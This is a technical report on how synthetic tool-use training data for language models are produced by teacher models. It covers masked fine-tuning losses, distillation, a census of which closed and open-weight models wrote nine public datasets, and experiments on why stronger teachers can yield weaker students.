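# Open tool-use training data written by frontier models: methods, cost, licensing, provenance and inherited behaviour

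## What tool-use training data are, and why other models write them

Tool-use training data are collections of worked examples from which a language model learns to operate other programs, such as those that search the web, query a database or run shell commands. By itself, a language model only produces text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To use a program, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, then runs the program and adds the result to the model's text. Universities and companies have published many such datasets that anyone can download.

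Most of the content of these datasets came from another language model, called the teacher. The model that trains on the teacher's outputs is the student, and it is usually the weaker of the two. The teacher is often a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time. Many frontier models are closed, which means their owners sell access as a service but don't release the weights, the numbers set by training. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run under a stated licence.

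### One record, part by part

Suppose a shop wants an assistant that answers questions about orders. A training record for it (this one is invented) opens with a tool definition, which gives the program's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes:

```json
{"name": "get_order",
 "description": "Look up the status of one order",
 "parameters": {"type": "object",
                "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}},
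                "required": ["order_id"]}}
```

Next comes the customer's request: will order 4417 arrive by Friday 11 December? The model writes a line or two of reasoning, to the effect that the answer depends on the delivery date and that the tool can supply it. Then it writes the call:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}
```

The model stops here. The harness runs the lookup and appends the tool's output, `{"status": "shipped", "expected": "2026-12-14"}`. The model now has that output in its context and answers that the parcel is on its way but should arrive on Monday the 14th, three days late.

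The whole sequence is a trajectory. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ACC*, use a notation in which the order record becomes

$$\tau = (q, \; r_1, a_1, o_1, \; r_2, y).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ a stretch of reasoning, $a$ an action such as a tool call, $o$ the tool's reply and $y$ the final answer. A longer task repeats $r$, $a$ and $o$ for each round with the tool.

Commercial services use much the same layout. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a programming interface in which developers define a tool's arguments in the standard JSON Schema notation, and each call has an identifier that the tool's reply can refer to. The page also warns that a model may write invalid JSON or make up parameters that are not in the tool's definition. So a model has to learn the format from the training data, as well as how to choose a tool and what to do with the reply.

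### What the student learns to predict

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student reads the record from left to right and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that the record actually contains. Only some positions count, however. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026), a recipe for training search agents, expresses this with a mask. For a single record of $L$ tokens the loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is

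$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{L} m_j \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}).$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $x_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the student's probability. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for reasoning, tool calls and the final answer, and 0 for the request and the tool replies. In the order record, it is 1 on the reasoning, the JSON call and the closing answer, and 0 on the tool definition, the customer's question and the line with the delivery date. Where the mask is 1, a token the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

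*Davinci-Tool* (2026), which used 30,395 demonstrations, masks tool outputs, leaving them out of the loss but keeping them in the context for later tokens. The student learns to write "Monday the 14th" after a tool reply that contains that date, but isn't trained to generate the reply itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes how a model trained without the mask generates page contents, field values and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool. The loss still falls smoothly, so the training curve doesn't reveal the problem.

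Su and colleagues argue that under this masked loss, a tool reply mostly matters for the next action, so the student gets little practice in combining evidence from distant turns. They turned trajectories into long documents, each containing the original question and the collected tool output, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to answer directly. Its score on MRCR, a test of tracking references through a long conversation, rose from 50.2 to 68.3.

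SFT also treats the teacher's call as the only correct one. If the shop had a second tool, `list_orders`, calling it might have worked just as well, but the loss would still rise if the student shifted probability to that call. *PACT* (2026) responds to this by supervising complete calls throughout training while gradually lowering their weight.

### Two meanings of distillation

Training a student on a teacher's outputs goes by the name of distillation, but the word first had a narrower meaning. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had the small network match the large network's probabilities, including those of the wrong answers. Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but still a far larger one than of being a carrot, and such ratios carry information about how the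 classifier generalises. To make the small probabilities count, they divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting them:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A higher temperature $T$ flattens the distribution. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, the smaller network's training set contained no 3s. The network still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after one bias in its output layer was corrected.

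For a language model, this kind of distillation compares two distributions at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}(\theta) = -\sum_j \sum_{v} q(v \mid x_{<j}) \log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<j}),$$

with $v$ running over the whole vocabulary and $q$ now the teacher's probability. When only the teacher's text is available, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, $q$ collapses to 1 on the token the teacher happened to write and 0 on all others. The inner sum then has a single term left, and the formula becomes the SFT loss. Say the teacher gave `get_order` a probability of 0.7 and `list_orders` 0.25, treating each name as one token. A student with the probabilities gets both numbers from one record. A student with the text gets `get_order` at full weight, and only many samples of the same request would reveal the 0.7.

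Text can still be a good substitute for the teacher's probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a machine-translation student to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. This required a sum over exponentially many possible sentences, so they instead trained the student on one high-probability translation from the teacher for each source sentence. For English to German, that translation had an average probability of only 1.3% under the teacher. The student still did better on this pair than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and about equally well on Thai to English. The networks were small and the task was narrow, but today's tool-use datasets rely on essentially the same procedure.

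Developers using a closed teacher seldom have a choice of method. Matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher's full distribution and a shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens). *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) reports that the strongest teachers for web agents usually provide neither. OpenAI's documentation says that its API returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens per position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands, and that support for individual settings differs by model. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message to expect from GPT-5-series models, which states that reasoning models do not support the option. Closed services also tend to withhold the reasoning, so the $r$ in a trajectory may be missing.

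Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats "synthetic data" as the better name for what people now call distillation. Because the looser word has stuck, this report uses "distillation" to mean training on sampled text, unless the context makes clear that it means training on the teacher's probabilities. Sampled text contains both the teacher's decisions, such as which tool to call, and its phrasing and tone, and a student trained on it has to fit both.

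### Why models took over the writing

Useful trajectories are usually longer than the order record, which a person could write in a few minutes. Su and colleagues gathered the web pages, source files and database tables behind 10,802 search, programming and database trajectories and mixed in some irrelevant material. The resulting examples ran from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens each. Anyone writing a trajectory by hand also needs a working environment, such as a live order database or a code repository with its tests, because an invented reply can easily contradict a later one. The writer must be able to solve the task, and must write down the reasoning before each call, which people at work rarely do. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *SENTINEL* that synthetic data became common for tool use because collecting human annotations on a large scale is expensive.

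By then model-written data were already normal for simpler material. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They repeatedly showed OpenAI's GPT-3 eight instructions from a growing pool and had it write new ones, then inputs and outputs to go with them. A filter dropped any instruction too similar to an existing one. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances, whose outputs averaged 19 words. An expert who checked 200 instances found the instruction, input and output all valid in only 54%. Even so, training on this material raised GPT-3's score on a test of unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of OpenAI's own instruction-trained version, which had used human annotations.

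*Self-Instruct* trained a model on data it had written itself. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started from the same seed tasks but had a stronger model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, write 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on these for under $100 more. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. The test was small, the judges had a stake in the result, and the authors warned of its limits, but it made the method look cheap and easy to copy. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models.

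Tool calls entered by a different route. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had GPT-J, a model of 6.7 billion parameters, annotate ordinary web text with calls to five tools, among them a calculator and a Wikipedia search. From a handful of examples the model proposed places for a call and wrote the arguments, and the researchers' software ran each call. They then kept a call only if

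$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau_f,$$

where $L^+$ is the model's loss on the following words given the call and its result, $L^-$ is the smaller of the losses with no call and with a call but no result, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold. In a sentence that reports 400 passes among 1,400 participants, for instance, a calculator result of 0.29 makes the coming "29%" easier to predict. The filter was severe: at a threshold of 1.0, 994 calculator examples survived. Apart from the expense of annotators, Schick and colleagues had a second reason to do without them, namely that the calls people find useful may not be the ones that help a model.

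*Toolformer* allowed at most one tool call per input at inference, so it did not produce multi-step trajectories. The multi-step format owes more to ReAct, a method from the same period that alternates free-text reasoning with actions and their results. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) places both at the start of the field. Later datasets combined ReAct's format with Alpaca's method, in which a strong model writes the whole record and a smaller one trains on it.

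### Five jobs for a model in one dataset

Writing a whole record involves several jobs. In a small weather example from van Duijn and colleagues, a proposer invents the user's goal, the tool and the correct answer; an actor makes the call and replies; a simulation supplies the forecast; and a verifier checks the result. Conversations with several exchanges also need someone to play the customer, so the order record involves five jobs.

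| Job | What it contributes to the order record | Does the student learn to predict it? | Who or what else could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | The question about order 4417, often the tool definition too | No | Real customers, templates |
| Imitating tools | The reply with the delivery date | No | A real order database |
| Imitating users | Any later message, such as a request to cancel | No | A person, logs of past conversations |
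| Producing trajectories | The reasoning, the call and the answer | Yes | A person, or the student itself |
| Judging | The verdict that keeps or discards the record | No | A program that checks the call and its outcome |

Different models can do these jobs, and one job can have several authors. Su and colleagues started with trajectories that had verified answers but no explicit reasoning, and used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking to write the reasoning. For search and database questions, they kept only reasoning that reached the right answer. On programming tasks, the model succeeded about 10% of the time, too rarely to be practical, so they gave it the correct patch and had it write reasoning to match.

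A dataset can also depend on a strong model without containing any of that model's tool calls. In *SENTINEL*, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, using a reward to score its attempts. The model produced every training trajectory itself, but language models analysed its failures and, in a separate step, wrote new tasks aimed at them. Its success rate on a simulated retail help desk rose from 66.4% to 74.9%, a larger gain than with generic synthetic tasks, so the choice of tasks itself contributed to the improvement.

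Judging is also easy to overlook, because a judge may add no tokens to the data even though it determines which trajectories the student trains on. A team that replaces a closed teacher with an open-weight one, but keeps a closed model to grade the results, still depends on the closed model. If a dataset's documentation names only the model that produced the trajectories, readers can't tell who or what wrote the tasks, simulated the tools and users, and decided what to keep.

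## Which models wrote the main open tool-use datasets

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote most of the text in the best-known open tool-use datasets of 2023. Since 2025, open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi, GLM and OpenAI's GPT-OSS have taken over much of this work. Closed models still contribute more than a list of teacher models shows, because they help to select tasks and wrote older records that merged collections include. The comparison below covers nine datasets whose papers describe how the work was divided.

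### 2023: OpenAI's models in most of the jobs

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made fairly little use of a closed model. Its dataset, APIBench, teaches a model to choose among the machine-learning models in three online libraries and write the code that loads the chosen one. The 1,645 correct calls came from the libraries' documentation. GPT-4 wrote only the requests, ten for each call, with instructions not to reveal the name of the API (the interface through which a program accepts calls). The researchers wrote 18 examples by hand to guide it, and said that an open model such as LLaMA could do the same job. Each record has a request and a call but no tool reply.

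Almost every word in ToolAlpaca's 3,938 records is model output, including the parts that look like data from the outside world. Tang, Deng and colleagues (2023) took the names and short introductions of 500 APIs from a public directory and had ChatGPT invent the rest of the documentation. ChatGPT also wrote the requests, answered follow-up questions as the user, and made up the tools' replies. GPT-3.5 played the assistant because ChatGPT sometimes broke the required output format. Other papers from that year use "ChatGPT" to mean gpt-3.5-turbo, so it is hard to tell how different the two models were. A human annotator who checked 100 records judged 92% of the tool replies effective, but found the actions and final answer accurate in only 80% of the records.

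In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) also relied on a single OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, but connected it to real tools. They collected 16,464 APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace, and had the model write requests that would need a few of them. The same model then tried to fulfil each request with live calls. Since even GPT-4 often failed at this, they let the model abandon a failing approach and try another, and kept only the attempts that passed. The dataset, ToolBench, has 126,486 request-solution pairs and took 469,585 real calls to build. People contributed 48 seed examples.

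In *AgentTuning* (2023), Zeng, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4, which they identified as gpt-4-0613, for longer tasks such as shopping on a simulated website or working at a computer's command line. They could not afford GPT-4 for all the web-navigation tasks, so they used GPT-3.5 for some. Most tasks came from the training sets of existing benchmarks. For the command-line tasks, GPT-4 wrote the task, a reference solution and a script to compare an attempt's result with the reference result, and a second instance of GPT-4 made the attempt. For some of the database tasks, the researchers already had the correct query and asked GPT-4 only for the thoughts that might have led to it. They kept 1,866 trajectories in the final dataset, AgentInstruct.

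### From 2024: open-weight models as writers

Open-weight models were already writing tool-use data in June 2024, though the shift to them is usually dated to 2025. For *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) had four open-weight models write 40,000 records each, with each record containing a request and the matching calls. Software ran the calls, and another language model, which their description of the pipeline does not name, judged whether the results fitted the request. They released about 60,000 records from the two best models, DeepSeek-V2-Chat and Mixtral-8x22B, under the CC BY 4.0 licence. Judging by how many of each model's records passed every check, DeepSeek-V2-Chat wrote about 56% of the released records.

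The same Salesforce research group then returned to a closed teacher model for *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of whole conversations between a customer and a shop or airline assistant, with an average of seven tool calls each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the assistant. Together, GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 wrote and checked the tasks and simulated the dialogues. The public release has 5,000 trajectories.

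In *Toucan* (2025), Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues used open-weight models for all the named writing and judging jobs. Five models wrote tasks, and three produced the trajectories using real tools from 495 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to programs. The dataset has 1,527,259 trajectories and is more than ten times the size of ToolBench.

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenThoughts-Agent, a set of 100,000 trajectories for programming and command-line work. A compressed version of the open-weight GLM-4.7 wrote all of them. Some of the tasks came from people's questions on Stack Exchange, and others from synthetic bug reports. The researchers used the length of responses from OpenAI's closed GPT-5-nano as a sign of each task's difficulty. Every task got at least one attempt, and those with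 longer GPT-5-nano responses got more.

*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines ten public datasets with 2,937 new records. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B wrote the new records, including the tool replies, and also graded them.

### The census

The table lists the models that did each of the five jobs for each dataset. A dash means the paper describes no model doing that job. For UniToolCall, the table covers only the new records.

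| Dataset | Date | Records | Writing tasks | Tools | Imitating users | Producing trajectories | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIBench | May 2023 | About 16,450 | GPT-4 | Not run | — | — (calls from documentation) | — |
| ToolAlpaca | June 2023 | 3,938 | ChatGPT | Imitated by ChatGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | — (fixed rules) |
| ToolBench | July 2023 | 126,486 | GPT-3.5 | Run | — | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |
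| AgentInstruct | October 2023 | 1,866 | Existing benchmarks, GPT-4 | Run | — | GPT-4, some GPT-3.5 | Programs, some written by GPT-4 |
| APIGen (xLAM-60k) | June 2024 | About 60,000 | DeepSeek-V2-Chat, Mixtral-8x22B | Run | — | DeepSeek-V2-Chat, Mixtral-8x22B | Programs and an unnamed model |
| APIGen-MT | April 2025 | 5,000 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 | Run | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Programs, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 |
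| Toucan | October 2025 | 1,527,259 | Mistral-Small, Devstral-Small, GPT-OSS, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-32B | Run | The trajectory models | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-32B | Rules, Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-120B |
| UniToolCall, new part | 2026 | 2,937 | Qwen3-32B | Imitated by Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 2026 | 100,000 | Existing task sets, forum questions, model rewrites | Run | — | GLM-4.7 | Rules, GPT-5-nano for task difficulty |

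Four of the nine datasets (44%) have trajectories written by a closed model: ToolAlpaca, ToolBench, AgentInstruct and APIGen-MT. All four also used a closed model for some other job. APIBench and OpenThoughts-Agent used one only for other jobs, which brings the number of datasets that used a closed model to six (67%). The papers for the remaining three, APIGen, Toucan and the new part of UniToolCall, name no closed model for any job, although APIGen's judge could be one.

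All nine datasets name the source of their calls or trajectories. The sample consists of datasets with detailed papers, so this is unsurprising and can't be taken as an estimate for all downloadable datasets. The counts exclude several prominent collections: ToolACE, Hermes Function-Calling, NVIDIA's Nemotron tool-calling and terminal data, SWE-smith, ToolMind and SERA. Adding them could change the percentages considerably because the sample is so small.

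Other papers' comparisons include some facts about the missing sets. Xu and colleagues list 11,300 trajectories with simulated tool replies for ToolACE, and 11,570 with replies from executed tools for Hermes Function-Calling. NVIDIA's Nemotron data has 310,051 tool-calling trajectories, but Xu and colleagues found no public information on where the tool definitions came from or whether the tools were run. Liang and colleagues place ToolMind with ToolACE and APIGen-MT among the datasets in which several simulated agents produce the dialogue. Raoof and colleagues list 264,000 training examples for the Nemotron-Terminal model and at most 47,000 for SERA's dataset.

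Six of the nine datasets actually ran the tools, and two had a model make up the tools' replies. Real tools can break or disappear. Qin and colleagues first found 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464. A year later, Liu and colleagues kept 3,539 of those, partly because many returned errors and partly because they dropped any API that took no parameters.

### Did the field move to open-weight teachers?

These nine datasets suggest that tool-use data has mostly shifted from closed to open-weight writers. Closed models wrote the trajectories in three of the five datasets from 2023 and 2024 and the requests in a fourth, while open-weight models wrote the fifth. Open-weight models wrote the trajectories in three of the four datasets from 2025 and 2026.

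Counting records supports the same conclusion, but the result depends heavily on one dataset, Toucan. The table covers about 1.83 million records, excluding APIBench, which has no model-written trajectories. Closed models produced the trajectories in roughly 137,000 of these records, or 7.5%. Toucan accounts for 84% of the total, and without it the closed models' share rises to 46%, nearly all of it from ToolBench.

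The two Salesforce datasets don't fit the supposed shift from GPT-4 to open-weight models. APIGen used open-weight models in 2024, when GPT-4 was still a common choice, and APIGen-MT used GPT-4o in 2025. This is probably because APIGen-MT's data is harder to write. An APIGen record needs a correct set of calls in response to one message, while an APIGen-MT trajectory needs an assistant that follows a shop's rules through a dozen turns. Open-weight models could write usable single calls well before they could reliably handle long conversations.

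OpenThoughts-Agent is a partial exception because GPT-5-nano influenced the choice of tasks. For any of the newer sets, the table also can't show whether an open-weight teacher learned from a closed model's outputs. It may have, which would make the closed model an indirect source.

### What made the move possible

In 2023, dataset builders had little choice but to use proprietary models, because open models were too unreliable at tool use to write good examples. Vicuna-13B, an open model, got only 16% of Tang and colleagues' simulated-tool tasks right before they trained it, against 75% for GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues likewise described open models as far inferior to GPT-4 and ChatGPT at agent tasks. *AgentBank* (October 2024) still gave this gap as the reason trajectories were commonly collected from GPT-4.

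Prabhakar and colleagues reproduce April 2025 results from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls. DeepSeek-V3 solved 18.6% of the multi-turn problems, and GPT-4o solved 41% or 47.6%, depending on how it received the tool definitions. On simulated retail and airline tasks, DeepSeek-V3 solved 40.6% and GPT-4o solved 52.9%. The researchers do not give these scores as their reason for picking GPT-4o, but they kept only successful conversations and allowed at most three attempts at each, so a weaker assistant would have left them with less data.

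Half a year later, Xu and colleagues reported that Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of moderate size, scored 43.1% on the multi-turn part, slightly above GPT-4.1 and slightly below GPT-4.5. The two sets of results aren't fully comparable, since DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher in the later one. In 2026, Raoof and colleagues tried four open-weight teachers and one closed one, and the closed model produced the weakest student.

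Automatic checking also lowered the standard that a teacher model had to meet. If a program can discard bad records, a less reliable teacher mainly needs more attempts, averaging $1/p$ per usable record at a pass rate of $p$. In the APIGen experiment, DeepSeek-V2-Chat passed 84% of the time, or about 1.2 attempts per usable record. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed 34% of the time, or about 2.9 attempts. Most of the smaller model's failures were calls that did not run or had the wrong format, which software can detect without help from a stronger model. GPT-4's output needed this kind of filtering too. Outside the web-navigation tasks, AgentInstruct kept about 15 trajectories for every 100 instructions.

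Checks of this sort work less well for the quality of a request or the tone of an answer, so builders still use a model to judge those. By 2025 open-weight models could do this too. Xu and colleagues chose Kimi-K2 to grade tasks because it combined good agreement with human ratings and a low cost. Liang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B score its own records to avoid depending on a proprietary model, but a model that grades itself may well overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

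Dataset builders had practical reasons to switch to open-weight models once the quality was good enough. Xu and colleagues complain of a shortage of tool-use data under permissive licences, and a closed provider's terms can make such data harder to release. Open-weight models also show their reasoning, which closed services now mostly withhold. The weights remain available after a provider retires a model, so another team can repeat the work with the same teacher.

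### Old teachers in merged datasets

Much of the training data now in circulation combines earlier datasets converted to a common format. UniToolCall is a good example because Liang and colleagues published the number of records they kept from each source, along with the processing steps. Their tables don't name the teacher models, so the last column below adds them from the original papers for the three sources that are also in the census.

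| Public source | Records kept | Share of the public part | Who wrote the calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toucan | 319,669 | 82.6% | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-32B |
| APIGen | 28,666 | 7.4% | DeepSeek-V2-Chat, Mixtral-8x22B |
| ToolAlpaca | 2,429 | 0.6% | GPT-3.5 |
| Seven other datasets | 36,359 | 9.4% | Not given in the merged dataset's tables |

The new records by Qwen3-32B make up only 0.75% of the 390,060 records in the full corpus, so naming it as the teacher based on the new generation pipeline alone would leave out most of the data. The student, Qwen3-8B, learned from at least six models, including a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Only a tiny share of the corpus can be confirmed as written by closed models, but the seven remaining sources are fifteen times as large as ToolAlpaca's contribution, and any of them could contain more closed-model data.

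Filtering also changes the mixture. Fewer than a quarter of Toucan's 1,367,983 converted records survived, compared with more than half of ToolAlpaca's, so the proportions in the original datasets don't show what the student saw. ToolAlpaca and two other old sources also supplied 729 of the 6,163 test conversations. These are separate from the training records, but their requests and tool definitions are similar in style to some of the training data, which may make them easier for the student than unfamiliar material.

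Developers can also mix datasets during training without publishing a merged file. Zeng and colleagues trained their models with a weight of 0.2 on AgentInstruct and 0.8 on general conversations that users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and shared online. A description of AgentInstruct alone would therefore leave out most of the training mixture.

A dataset can reuse material from an older one without using the same teacher model. APIGen took 3,539 of its 3,673 tools from ToolBench, but new models wrote the requests and calls. Similarly, Raoof and colleagues took tasks from SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic software bugs, and had GLM-4.7 write new solutions. This replaces the old trajectories but keeps the old choice of problems, which can matter a great deal. When they compared 95 sources of tasks, always with new trajectories, SWE-smith came first. A set labelled AgentTuning-OS, apparently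 the command-line tasks that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, came last, and the student trained on it solved none of the 100 software problems in one test. The AgentTuning-OS set started from just 647 instructions, so its poor result may be due as much to a lack of variety as to GPT-4's writing.

Researchers still use ToolBench with its original text. *ToolGate* (2026) calls it a widely adopted data source for later work, and *ToolOmni* (2026) lists it first in its account of data curation. New projects can therefore depend on solutions that GPT-3.5 wrote in 2023, even if all new datasets use open-weight teachers.

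## Choosing a teacher model

In two June 2026 studies of command-line work, the teacher that solved the most tasks produced the worst student. This is unexpected, since the strongest available model makes the fewest mistakes and so seems the natural choice of teacher. The reasons for the result are only partly clear, and in some cases a stronger teacher did help.

### Five teachers, one student

Raoof and colleagues gave five models the same mix of programming and command-line tasks and collected 10,000 trajectories from each. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on each set and tested the five students on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 hand-written command-line tasks, and OpenThoughts-TBLite has 100 similar ones at four levels of difficulty. The third was a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real bugs in Python projects. The table gives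 the percentage of tasks each student solved, with standard errors.

| Teacher | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenThoughts-TBLite | SWE-bench Verified sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 (compressed) | 8.61 ± 1.40 | 17.86 ± 1.60 | 28.00 ± 1.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8.24 ± 1.06 | 14.19 ± 1.51 | 33.33 ± 1.83 |
| GLM 5 | 7.50 ± 1.18 | 14.30 ± 1.78 | 33.00 ± 1.60 |
| GLM 4.6 (compressed) | 6.37 ± 1.24 | 16.99 ± 1.80 | 26.00 ± 1.67 |
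| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.75 ± 0.99 | 10.42 ± 1.55 | 21.67 ± 1.33 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the best of the five at solving these benchmarks itself, but its student came last on all three. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its student solved about three of the 89 tasks, while GLM 4.7's student solved about eight. That difference is nearly three times its standard error, and the differences on the other two benchmarks are at least as clear.

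The order at the top is much less certain. Raoof and colleagues ranked GLM 4.7 first because they rescaled the benchmarks to count equally. On a plain average, Kimi K2.5's student scored slightly higher than GLM 4.7's (18.59 against 18.16) because it was better at fixing bugs. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they come from repeating the tests, not the training.

This experiment can't show why Codex was a poor teacher. The researchers matched the tasks and the number of trajectories, but the teachers still differed in which tasks they solved, how they approached them and how much of their reasoning was available to a student model.

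### Terminal-Lego: the same solved tasks from four teachers

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, removed the first of those differences. They built Terminal-Lego, a set of 15,389 command-line tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the instructions, files, reference solutions and tests, and the researchers kept a task only if its solution passed its tests in a fresh container. Four teachers then attempted the tasks, and the comparison used only the roughly 8,100 tasks that all four solved. All scores below are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

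| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Opus was by far the best solver but the worst teacher at both student sizes, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst solver and the best teacher at both. However, GLM-5 beat Qwen3.5-Plus at solving and also produced a better 32B student, so better solvers were not always worse teachers.

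Using only shared tasks is a fair way to compare how the teachers work, but it leaves out the hard tasks that only a strong teacher can solve, which are a good reason to pay for one. The tasks that Opus wrote may also have been unusually easy for it, which could partly explain why its trajectories are so short. DeepSeek's set also provides more practice than Opus's, with about 59,000 turns compared with about 31,000 in the same number of trajectories.

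### Were the better trajectories just longer?

Yang, Tao and colleagues tested whether the length of training examples matters by having DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each. They trained one student on the shortest successful attempt at each task and another on the longest. The short attempts averaged 8.9 turns and the long ones 12.2. The 32B student scored slightly higher when trained on the short attempts (13.9% against 12.7%), even though the long ones had more errors and recoveries to learn from.

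They also removed every trajectory in which the terminal had printed an error message, which left 1,700 tasks common to all four teachers. DeepSeek's 32B student still came first with 19.1%, and Opus's came last with 10.5%. DeepSeek's student scored 1.5 points lower than with the full set, while the others scored 4 to 6 points lower. Practice at recovering from errors can't explain DeepSeek's lead.

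Even the short attempts in the length test had more than twice as many turns as a typical Opus trajectory, so the test provides little evidence about the difference between four turns and seven. Raoof and colleagues found that dropping trajectories of fewer than five turns raised their student's average score by 3.5 points, even with the total number of tokens held equal. That filter would remove an average Opus trajectory. A student may need trajectories with some minimum number of turns, beyond which extra turns add little.

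### The Targeted Observation Ratio

Yang, Tao and colleagues think that the important difference is how often a teacher looks before it acts. They sort commands into observations, such as listing a folder or reading a file, and actions, such as editing a file or running a script. Their Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR) is the share of actions that follow an earlier observation of a related path:

$$\mathrm{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \exists\, o \in \mathcal{O},\; o \prec a \,\wedge\, \mathrm{align}(o,a)\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

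$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions in a trajectory and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations. The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before", and $\mathrm{align}(o,a)$ is true when observation $o$ covers the file or folder that action $a$ uses.

Suppose an agent has to correct the date format in a shop's export script. In this invented trajectory it runs seven commands:

| Step | Command | Type | Earlier look at a related path? |
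|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `ls /app` | Observation | |
| 2 | `cat /app/export.py` | Observation | |
| 3 | `sed -i 's/%m-%d/%d-%m/' /app/export.py` | Action | Yes, steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | `mkdir /srv/reports` | Action | No |
| 5 | `python3 /app/export.py` | Action | Yes, steps 1 and 2 |
| 6 | `chmod 644 /srv/reports/orders.csv` | Action | No |
| 7 | `head /srv/reports/orders.csv` | Observation | |

Two of the four actions have support, so the TOR is 2/4, or 50%. Step 7 is a sensible check of the result, but it comes too late to count. If the agent had run it before step 6, the TOR would be 75%. The measure therefore excludes much of the checking that agents do. In 48% of the DeepSeek turns that combined observation and action, the only observation came after the action.

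The real averages were far lower than in this example: 2.5% for Opus, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Their 32B students fall in the same order. Four teachers are too few to establish a relationship, so the researchers ran several experiments on the behaviour itself.

In the first, they masked the DeepSeek turns that contained only observations, so the student could read them but was no longer trained to write them. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the 8B student's from 10.5% to 3.8%. But masking also cut the trained turns per trajectory from 7.3 to 4.4, so some of the drop may come from training on fewer turns.

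A second test kept the number of masked turns equal. The 32B student scored 17.2% with targeted observations masked, 19.1% with random observation turns masked, and 19.7% with untargeted observations masked. The order fits the paper's theory, but one task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is worth 1.1 points, so the gap between targeted and random masking is less than two tasks. Choosing the DeepSeek attempts with the highest TOR on the same hard tasks gave a score of 14.6%, compared with 11.8% for choosing those with the lowest.

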